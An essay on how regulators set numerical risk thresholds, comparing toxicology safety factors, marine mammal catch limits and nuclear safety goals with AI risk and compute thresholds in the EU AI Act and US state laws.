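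In 1983, Michael Dourson and Jerry Stara looked for evidence behind the tenfold safety factors. In 92% of 490 data sets on lethal doses in rats, a tenth of the dose that killed half the rats would have killed no more than about one in 700. This supports a tenfold allowance for individual differences, but laboratory rats vary less than people do, and sudden death may be a poor guide to the effects of small doses over a lifetime.

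Body size accounts for part of the factor of 10 used for differences between species. Large animals process most chemicals more slowly for their weight, and a common rule scales the dose by the fourth root of the ratio of body weights. A 70 kg person weighs 280 times as much as a 250 g rat, and the fourth root of 280 is about 4, which leaves a factor of 2.5 for other differences. For a 30 g mouse, the scaling is about 7, which leaves only 1.4. The same factor of 10 is therefore more cautious when the data come from rats than from mice.

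The factor of 10 for differences between people is harder to defend as cautious. WHO guidance from 2014 estimates how far below the typical person's dose one must go to protect all but the most sensitive 1%. Across chemicals, the median is just under 10, and the 90% range runs from about 2 to 42. A factor of 10 therefore has only about an even chance of being large enough to protect 99% of people from any given chemical, though the chance is higher if protecting 95% is sufficient. The traditional method does not specify what share of people to protect, so nobody can show that 10 is the right number in the way Wade could for the 20th percentile.

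### The benchmark dose

The NOAEL also gives an advantage to companies with poor studies, because a smaller study is more likely to lead to a higher permitted dose. Suppose a chemical damages the liver in 5% of rats at 10 mg/kg a day and in none without exposure. In a group of 10 rats, there is a 60% chance that none will show damage at that dose, so the researchers could report that dose as harmless. In a group of 50, the chance is 8%.

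Kenny Crump proposed an alternative in 1984. Analysts fit a curve to the animals' responses and find the *benchmark dose*, the dose that raises their risk by a chosen amount, often 10%. They use the lower confidence limit on that dose as the starting point, for the same reason that Nmin is below the survey estimate.

Suppose that the risk to the imagined rats at dose d is 1 − e^(−qd), and that 20 of 50 rats develop liver damage at 100 mg/kg. The best estimate of q is 0.0051, which puts the 10% benchmark dose at 21 mg/kg. The data are also compatible with a risk as high as 53% at 100 mg/kg, which would put the benchmark dose at 14 mg/kg. Dividing this lower benchmark dose by 100 gives a safe dose of 0.14 mg/kg. If the study had instead found damage in 4 of 10 rats, the best estimate would be the same, but the lower benchmark dose would be 9 mg/kg and the safe dose 0.09 mg/kg, so a smaller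 study now leads to a stricter limit.

Agencies still use the NOAEL when they lack enough data to fit the curve that the benchmark dose requires. When they do use the benchmark dose, analysts still divide its lower limit by the tenfold factors. That limit corresponds to a risk of up to 10% in the animals, so the safety of the final dose depends on this division.

### Stacked factors and missed effects

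Multiplying several cautious factors gives a result more cautious than any of them. Suppose that the true allowance needed for differences between species has a median of 3 and exceeds 10 for only one chemical in twenty, and that the same is true, independently, for differences between people. Each factor of 10 is then enough 95% of the time. Their product of 100 is enough 99% of the time, whereas 49 would be enough 95% of the time. With a third factor of the same kind, the product is 1,000, but 217 would be enough 95% of the time. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses further factors when a study is short or found harm at every dose, or when important studies are missing, and generally keeps the total to 3,000 or less. Wade's method avoids this problem by testing the percentile and the recovery factor together in simulations.

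Safety factors help little if the animal study measured the wrong effect. In 2015 the European Food Safety Authority limited bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics and can linings, to 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. It converted a dose linked to kidney changes in mice to the equivalent human dose, then divided by 150. In 2023 it instead used changes in the immune cells of mice, which occurred at far lower doses. Although it divided by only 50, the limit fell 20,000-fold, to 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram a day. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment disputed the new basis and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher. Applying a safety factor does not resolve the two agencies' disagreement about which changes in a mouse count as harm to a person.

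### Who has to supply the evidence

Children may be more sensitive than adults to some pesticides, and they eat more relative to their weight. After a 1993 report by the National Academy of Sciences on this problem, Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996. It requires the EPA to add another tenfold margin for infants and children when it sets limits on pesticide residues in food. The agency may use a different margin only if reliable data show that it will be safe for infants and children.

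If the imagined liver toxin were a pesticide, its safe dose would be 0.014 mg/kg unless such data justified a limit closer to 0.14 mg/kg. The manufacturer gains from the higher limit, so it has a reason to pay for studies on young animals. Without the clause, anyone who wanted the lower limit would first have to find evidence of harm to children, and the manufacturer would benefit from not studying the question. The rule-out test for AI assigns the burden of proof in a similar way.

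How well this works depends on what data the EPA accepts as reliable. In 2020 Olga Naidenko, a scientist at the campaigning organisation Environmental Working Group, reviewed EPA assessments of 47 pesticides and found that the agency had kept the full tenfold factor for food in only a small minority. In 2023 the EPA proposed dropping the factor for acephate, an insecticide that acts on nerves, partly because of laboratory tests on cells. Its advisers on children's health had warned that such tests could not rule out a hazard.

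Marine mammal law assigns the burden of proof less consistently. A stock of unknown status gets a recovery factor of 0.5, and anyone who wants a higher one needs evidence. But abundance estimates become less reliable with age, and from the ninth year after a survey Bettridge tells analysts to adjust Nmin for changes that may have occurred since. If they have no reliable way to do so, both Nmin and PBR become unknown. Bettridge says an unknown PBR does not mean a PBR of zero, so a stock with the poorest data can have no numerical limit.

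The House of Representatives' discussion draft *To amend the Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972* (July 2025) would make such gaps more common. It would require Nmin to be based on systematic and complete surveys, and would treat PBR as unknown if they did not cover the stock's whole range. Only documented deaths would count against the limit. PBR would then do little to restrict a fleet operating where nobody surveys the stock or records deaths.

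The draft would also remove the recovery factor, which would double the limit for most stocks of unknown status and raise the right whale's limit from 0.76 to 7.6 a year. In Wade's model, a population with precise surveys and one hidden twofold error would settle at 45% of K without the factor, compared with 79% with it. The draft would change the goal from the population size that gives the highest productivity to the number needed for continued survival.

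According to the draft's findings, officials have applied "subjective factors", including the precautionary principle, where Congress intended an objective use of data. A memo from the House Committee on Natural Resources (2025) argues that the changes would reduce regulatory uncertainty. The 95% standard and the 10% delay in recovery are value judgements. But Congress wrote the recovery factor into the law, and choosing a factor of 1 for every stock is also a judgement, namely that hidden errors are too rare or too small to allow for. In a letter published by Earthjustice, opponents called the proposed definitions politically driven and said that agencies already use the best available science.

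Nick Begich of Alaska, the sponsor, told a hearing that the draft was "a first step" and not a final product, according to Cusick's *House panel debates overhaul of marine mammal law* (2025). Congress amended the Marine Mammal Protection Act in June 2026 through *Alaska's Right to Ivory Sales and Tradition Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which concerns Alaska Native handicrafts and ivory and does not change the PBR formula.

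## Why the acceptable level of AI risk cannot yet be estimated

Wade could tune the marine mammal limit because it had a numerical goal, and a growth equation linked yearly deaths to that goal. AI regulators have neither. Governments have not settled what chance of a catastrophe they would accept in return for the benefits of AI, and nobody can reliably calculate how much a particular model adds to that chance.

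### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of limit for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood and severity of harm. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards, and a *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation.

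| Threshold | Example | How hard it is to check | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | AI may raise the chance that a terrorist group acquires a biological weapon by at most 0.01 percentage points | Very hard, because estimates are unreliable | Help to set capability thresholds, and count as one consideration in release decisions |
| Capability | The model can guide people through acquiring such a weapon | Easier, through tests of the model | Trigger stronger safeguards |
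| Compute | Training took more than 10^25 operations, the figure in EU law | Easy, even before training starts | Pick out models for closer scrutiny |

Only risk thresholds are defined in terms of harm. A harmless model can exceed a compute threshold, and a dangerous capability may do little damage if malicious people cannot access it. Risk thresholds can also express different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, so a developer can avoid spending heavily on a small cyber risk while neglecting a larger biological one. A developer that commits to a number before testing a model also has less room to decide afterward that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

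The same commitment gives the developer a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors, but they consider the poor quality of the estimates the main obstacle. The estimates are poor partly because there have been few incidents to learn from, and partly because developers know what their models can do while governments have the intelligence on who might misuse them.

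Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A developer first states how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a *risk model*, which traces the steps from a capability to a harm, and sets the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk would exceed the acceptable limit without further safeguards.

In their view, risk thresholds should for now inform decisions without determining them. Exceeding one might require the developer to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, but would not automatically block a release. A developer could keep a capability threshold that seems too lax by its own risk estimate if it had good reason to distrust the estimate. This is sensible given how weak the estimates are, but it leaves developers much discretion, since they can nearly always find a reason to distrust an estimate.

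### How much risk the benefits could justify

The economist Charles Jones has calculated how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. The simpler of the two models in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, has two rates. Each year of using advanced AI raises consumption per person at a rate g and brings a chance δ of extinction. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to

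c = c₀ × e^(gT)

and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

g > δ × v(c)

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6.

Let v be the value of life relative to extra consumption, which starts at 6 and rises as people grow richer. If AI raises growth to 10% a year and the yearly risk is 1%, the gain is 10% and the expected loss is 6%, so society should go ahead, then stop when v reaches 10. At a yearly risk of 2%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, so society should never begin. The initial break-even risk is one sixth of 10%, or about 1.7% a year.

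How soon v reaches 10 depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. When a person's consumption doubles, another dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. The table gives the best policy at a yearly risk of 1%, with today's consumption set to 1.

| γ | Value of a year of life, v(c) | Consumption at which to stop | Years of AI growth | Total risk of extinction |
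|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

In the second model, society faces the whole risk of extinction at once when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones calculates the highest risk that would still make adoption worthwhile.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
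|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption adds little to wellbeing when γ is 2 or 3, because wellbeing then has an upper limit. When γ is 2, an average American's life today already scores 6 out of 7. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more, because they directly offset the risk of death.

Giving more weight to future generations, through a lower discount rate, can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With a γ of 3 and infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 0.9% if death rates stay the same, but raises it from 27% to 91% if AI also halves the death rate. So even people who agree on γ could reach estimates of the acceptable risk that differ a hundredfold.

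Jones says that the yearly risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up" and does not claim to settle whether society should stop AI. The models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, but many people think extinction would be worse. They also leave out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Suppose that adopting AI today would carry a 3% risk. In the second model, with a γ of 2 and growth of 10%, waiting a year would be better if it lowered that risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points. Acting on that result would require far more precise estimates of risk than any that exist.

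### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

One way to estimate the harm is to measure how much AI helps people with a dangerous task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks similar to those involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

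The main measure was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps they tracked.

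A regulator may conclude that these models probably did not multiply an ordinary novice's chance of success at such a task by more than about 2.6. The trial does not establish whether the models helped, since the interval includes 1.

The interval is too wide to apply most risk thresholds. Suppose a group of novices has a 10 in 10,000 chance of completing a dangerous project without AI, and a regulator will let AI add at most 5 in 10,000. Under the central estimate, AI would add about 4 in 10,000, which is within the limit. At the top of the interval it would add 16, and at the bottom it would lower the chance by about 3. The starting figure of 10 in 10,000 is also a guess. If the true figure is 100 in 10,000, AI would add 42 even under the central estimate, which is over the limit.

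The regulator could apply the percentile rule from fisheries. If underestimating AI's help is nine times as bad as overestimating it, the regulator should plan for the 90th percentile, which is a multiple of about 2.1 if the estimate is roughly log-normal. The accuracy of that figure still depends on how well the trial represents the people and models that concern the regulator.

A larger trial would narrow the interval but would be very expensive. Researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. If only one novice in 1,000 could succeed without AI, they would need about 26,000 in each group. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

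The participants also differed from the people regulators worry about most. They did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and having to do so would make a real project harder. But a determined group might include a trained biologist and could work for longer than eight weeks.

Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025, which were more than a year old by October 2026. They warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, partly because newer systems make fewer errors in biology and users are becoming more skilled. Just as a fish stock that recovered under past ocean conditions may not recover under new ones, the trial's result may not hold as models and users change. Trials take months to run and publish, and developers release new models in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic each released one while this trial was running.

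### How nuclear regulators link a proxy to deaths

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set two numerical goals for the risk to people living near a nuclear plant. Their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, and their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

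Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) explains that regulators could hardly check these goals directly. The NRC's staff therefore derived proxies, the best known of which is a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 per reactor per year. Core damage means severe damage to the fuel that releases radioactive material from it. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, describes this figure as a stand-in for cancer deaths. A limit of one in 100,000 on large early releases of radioactive material is the stand-in for prompt deaths.

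A calculation links core damage to cancer. Suppose that cancer kills 2 in 1,000 people a year, so the goal allows the plant to add 2 deaths per million people a year. If a core damage accident would cause a fatal cancer in one in 250 neighbours, the goal permits one accident every 2,000 years. A limit of one every 10,000 years then leaves a fivefold margin.

Each step in such a calculation needs data. A fleet of 100 reactors at the limit would suffer core damage about once a century, too rarely to measure the rate by counting accidents. Engineers calculate it from failures of pumps, valves and power supplies, which are common enough to count. They then use physics to work out how much radioactive material is in the core, how much could escape and where it would go. They use health records of people exposed to radiation to relate dose to deaths, and ordinary death statistics for the baseline.

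Nuclear regulators worked without these methods for decades. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, published in 2025, engineers in the 1950s had too little operating experience to estimate how likely an accident was. Regulators instead relied on pessimistic assumptions about what could go wrong and required strong containment and distance from the public. The first method for estimating the overall risk of a reactor appeared in 1975, and the NRC's advisory committee proposed trial safety goals in 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident.

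The NRC still treats its safety goals as goals, not limits, and an NRC policy paper reserves them for general rules rather than individual licensing decisions. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI, although nuclear regulators have much better estimates.

A calculated link can also fail when the technology changes. NRC staff based their proxies on a large reactor producing 2,441 megawatts of heat. A new design might produce 5 megawatts and contain a tiny fraction of the radioactive material, so the Nuclear Innovation Alliance argues that the old limits may be far too strict for it. AI developers change their technology every few months, in ways that could make an old threshold too strict or too lax.

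The risk of deliberate attacks is difficult to calculate for both nuclear power and AI. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee cited sabotage, along with earthquakes, as a reason why operators would struggle to prove that a large fuel melt was much rarer than the committee's proposed goal. Sabotage is harder to predict than a pump failure because a saboteur looks for the weakest part of the plant. Many of the feared harms from AI also depend on people who would adapt to the safeguards.

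### Scenario models and expert estimates

Some researchers are trying to build a similar chain of calculations for AI. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) present a method for identifying and analysing risks, and Campos and colleagues (2025) present a wider framework. Both adapt practices from nuclear power and aviation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites both works and finds that the use of such methods for frontier AI is still limited.

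A scenario model divides a disaster into stages and gives each a probability. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a biological attack into five stages, from the first idea to the release, and asking different experts about each. Splitting the work this way makes it harder for one person to steer the result, and an expert can judge a single stage more easily than a whole attack.

Errors accumulate along the chain, however. Suppose experts give each of the five stages a 20% chance of success, and each estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction. The combined chance is about 1 in 3,000. If the estimates all err in the same direction, the true chance could be as low as 1 in 100,000 or as high as 1 in 100, a thousandfold range. If the factor of two is a 90% interval and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the range narrows to about twentyfold. The model also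 requires an estimate of how many groups are likely to try, which a developer has little way of knowing.

Where data are missing, the probabilities have to come from expert judgement, a process called *expert elicitation*. The biology trial allowed a rare test of such forecasts. In a companion study, specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, especially with AI. They also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which the trial cannot rule out because that multiple falls within its wide interval.

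Forecasters usually improve with prompt feedback. Predictions about laboratory trials can provide some of that feedback, but nobody can score a forecast of a catastrophe that has not happened. An estimate of "1 in 3,000" may still help a developer find which stage matters most and where a safeguard would reduce the risk most, even if the total is unreliable.

### Numbers from other industries

Koessler and colleagues use "X" and "Y" instead of numbers in their main example of a risk threshold. They found that regulators in other fields have chosen such numbers by copying another industry, inferring what people accept from their everyday behaviour, or weighing costs against benefits.

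Most regulators copy their risk limits from other industries. Many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. They agree much less about accidents that kill 1,000 people, for which limits range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. Copying is quick and spares regulators from defending a new number, but it assumes that the benefits and the cost of precautions are similar in both industries. In Jones's model, with a γ of 3, a one-off extinction risk of 1.9% is acceptable in return for 10% growth. That is 19,000 times the usual yearly limit for an individual. People who expect AI to transform the economy will think the usual limit absurdly strict, and others will think the model's figure reckless.

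Acceptable risk can be inferred from behaviour, such as how much people drive, without asking them abstract questions about the value of life. However, drivers choose to drive and gain from it themselves, whereas people harmed by an AI-assisted attack may never have used AI. Maritime regulators have instead used a form of cost–benefit analysis. They estimated aviation's benefit per death, using airline revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. For AI, revenue would miss much of the value of scientific discoveries.

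A regulator with an agreed number would still have to decide what that number covers. The US space industry once had separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. It replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. An AI regulator would have to divide any total among developers as well as hazards. If ten developers each released five models a year, each model could use only a fiftieth of the total.

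The regulator would also need to define the baseline for measuring added risk. If a developer is allowed to assume that its rivals will soon release equally dangerous models, it can claim that its own model adds almost no risk. If every developer reasons this way, each will appear to add almost no risk, however large the total becomes.

Researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD surveyed experts on many of these questions in autumn 2024 (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). They invited 379 people, and the 166 who took part rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

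| Subject of the statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Companies may play down risks to stay within a threshold | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods of estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to release a model | 1.22 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Whether exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on release | 0.00 |

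The experts broadly agreed that risk thresholds should influence release decisions but did not agree on whether thresholds should determine them. They gave only moderate support to using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, the role that Koessler and colleagues consider most important. They were also lukewarm about methods for choosing a risk threshold. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost–benefit analysis all scored about 0.6, and inferring acceptable risk from everyday behaviour scored −0.02.

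These averages are a rough guide. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and they acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem desirable. Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 paper on risk thresholds that supplied several of the survey's definitions.

Participants disagreed most about whether any thresholds should be based on training compute. Those from private companies leaned slightly against using compute to pick out models for further scrutiny, with an average of −0.17. The other participants favoured it, with an average of 0.79.

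## Training compute as a legal threshold for AI

Despite the experts' disagreement, legislators in Europe and the United States have written compute thresholds into their AI laws. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to build a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication.

Compute appeals to legislators mainly for practical reasons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, points out that a developer can estimate compute before training starts because it has to budget for the chips. Test results are available only once the model exists, and user numbers only after its release. There are fairly standard methods for measuring compute, and data centre operators may be able to check a developer's figure.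 Without outside checks, developers may decide for themselves that a law does not cover them. The report cites an earlier AI rule in New York that left this decision to companies and met with "widespread null compliance".

### How developers count it

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways of estimating the total. One starts from the model's design. For a large language model that uses all its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) at every step, training compute is approximately

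6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters. Austria's regulator puts its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens of training data.

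The other method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The guidelines give the example of Nvidia's H100 chip running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

For the EU's main threshold, the guidelines also settle which operations belong in the total:

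| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| All operations that update the model's parameters, including fine-tuning after the main run | Tests of the model's abilities or safety |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new one learns to imitate, known as distillation |
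| Further training by the same provider after release | Experiments that only teach the staff something |

Excluding parent models from the compute count leaves a gap. A developer could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a parent model, then 3 × 10^24 to train a smaller model to imitate it. The smaller model would be below the EU's threshold even though much of its ability came from the larger run.

The European Commission (2025) accepts any method of estimating compute that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used slightly more than 10^25.

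### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act distinguishes ordinary general-purpose models from those with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others of equivalent impact. As an indicative criterion, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it.

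Article 51 of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses this threshold or the provider learns that it will. Under the guidelines, providers are expected to estimate training compute before the main training run, so the notice may be due before the model has been trained.

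A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. It may submit test results, or forecasts if training is not finished. The Commission advises it to add details of the model's design and data. The burden of proof is on the provider, as it is on a pesticide maker that wants to avoid the extra margin for children. If the arguments are too weak, the Commission rejects them and the provider's duties still apply.

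The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must consider the criteria in an annex to the Act, which begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the training compute, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. Other criteria include test results and reach. One marker of reach is 10,000 registered business users. A provider may ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but must give new reasons.

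Companies that modify someone else's model usually do not have these duties. The European Commission counts them as providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP of further training.

The duties have applied since August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

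### Why 10^25

Recital 111 of the Act describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities and calls the figure an "initial threshold", to be adjusted as technology changes. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A from early 2025, says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. Training at that scale then cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies did it.

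These are reasons for watching a small group of wealthy developers. Neither document estimates how likely a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is to cause a disaster, so nobody can test that threshold against a stated goal the way Wade tested the marine mammal limit.

The Commission explained the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP in more detail. It estimated that training eight models with very roughly a billion parameters, the size that the Act associates with generality, had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records that an earlier working paper had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure tenfold after deciding that some of its original examples were unrepresentative, because academic and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research. The change reflected a judgement about whom the law should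 cover, and the Commission cited no new evidence about risk.

### Compute and revenue in American law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The order did not explain how the number was derived, and it was to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own. No publicly known model had reached that threshold at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

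In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. A narrower law, SB 53, followed in September 2025. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

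New York ended up with nearly the same rule as California. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $100 million in computing costs. The governor then negotiated amendments that replaced the cost threshold with California's revenue test. Illinois legislators were considering a bill with similar aims in 2025, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

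The revenue test spares small firms the cost of compliance, but the California and New York laws give no reason for setting the threshold at $500 million. Three months before California adopted the test, Bommasani and colleagues had advised against generic tests of a developer's size. Such tests can miss a small company with a dangerous model and cover a large company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Also requiring 10^26 operations solves the second problem, but a start-up with a very powerful model and $400 million in revenue would still escape the heavier duties.

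### How quickly the line goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, argue that this will soon make any fixed threshold outdated. If the compute needed falls by a factor of f each year, a developer can match a 10^25 model after t years with

10^25 / f^t

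The table shows this calculation for three rates. The last column gives the time until such a model falls below 10^23 FLOP and so no longer counts as general-purpose under the EU guidelines.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after three years | Years until below 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7.8 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.2 |
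| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 2.6 |

The rate at which the compute needed for a given performance falls is uncertain. Ho and colleagues (2024), whose study Al Ramiah and colleagues cite, estimated that it halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their 95% interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months, or from a 5.3-fold to a 1.8-fold fall each year. After three years, the compute needed would differ by a factor of about 25 between the two ends of that interval. The estimate is based on how well models released up to 2023 predict text, and the rate for a dangerous skill such as planning a cyberattack could be quite different.

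As the compute needed to match a model falls, so does the cost. Suppose a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs €30 million and the price of computation stays the same. Matching the model's performance three years later would cost about €1.1 million if the compute needed falls threefold each year, or about €140,000 if it falls sixfold. A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but it would then have to supervise universities and small firms as well as a few large companies.

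A regulator that wants to single out the most advanced models has to raise the threshold over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind top models grew 1.5 billion times in 14 years, or about 4.5-fold a year. If the most advanced models start at 10^25 FLOP, they reach about 9 × 10^26 after three years at that pace. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, matching the original model would by then take 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 2,500 times less. Recital 111 mentions more efficient algorithms as a reason to adjust the threshold but does not specify the direction, which depends on whether the law is supposed to track a fixed level of danger or the leading developers.

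### Models on the wrong side of the line

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. That total can only have grown, because a model's training compute never decreases. Llama 3 405B is still at nearly four times the threshold, although newer models have overtaken it. As the most advanced models improve, the presumption covers more models that do not match them, and the Commission has to deal with more rebuttals.

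Some capable models fall below the legal thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues listed Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1 among the noteworthy frontier models of March 2025. QwQ-32B has about 32 billion parameters. Even if Alibaba had trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the most in any of the Commission's examples, the formula would give only 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reported training the base model for R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active at a time. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

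Developers have also changed how they use computation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites pre-training compute as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong. Pre-training is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, but reinforcement learning has since become more important, and so has *test-time compute*, the computation a model uses when answering. The EU guidelines and the California law both count reinforcement learning, so a developer can't lower its total by moving compute to that stage. Neither counts test-time compute. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations per answer if it first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and about 2 × 10^15 if it writes 10,000. The longer reasoning may let it solve harder problems, but it doesn't change the model's legal status.

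### Compute as a first filter

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that nobody should use compute thresholds alone. If legislators use them at all, the thresholds may work best as an initial filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny with little effort. Koessler and colleagues also see them this way. Many false alarms are acceptable if the next step is a test or a rebuttal, because the developer of a harmless model then faces some paperwork and a delay.

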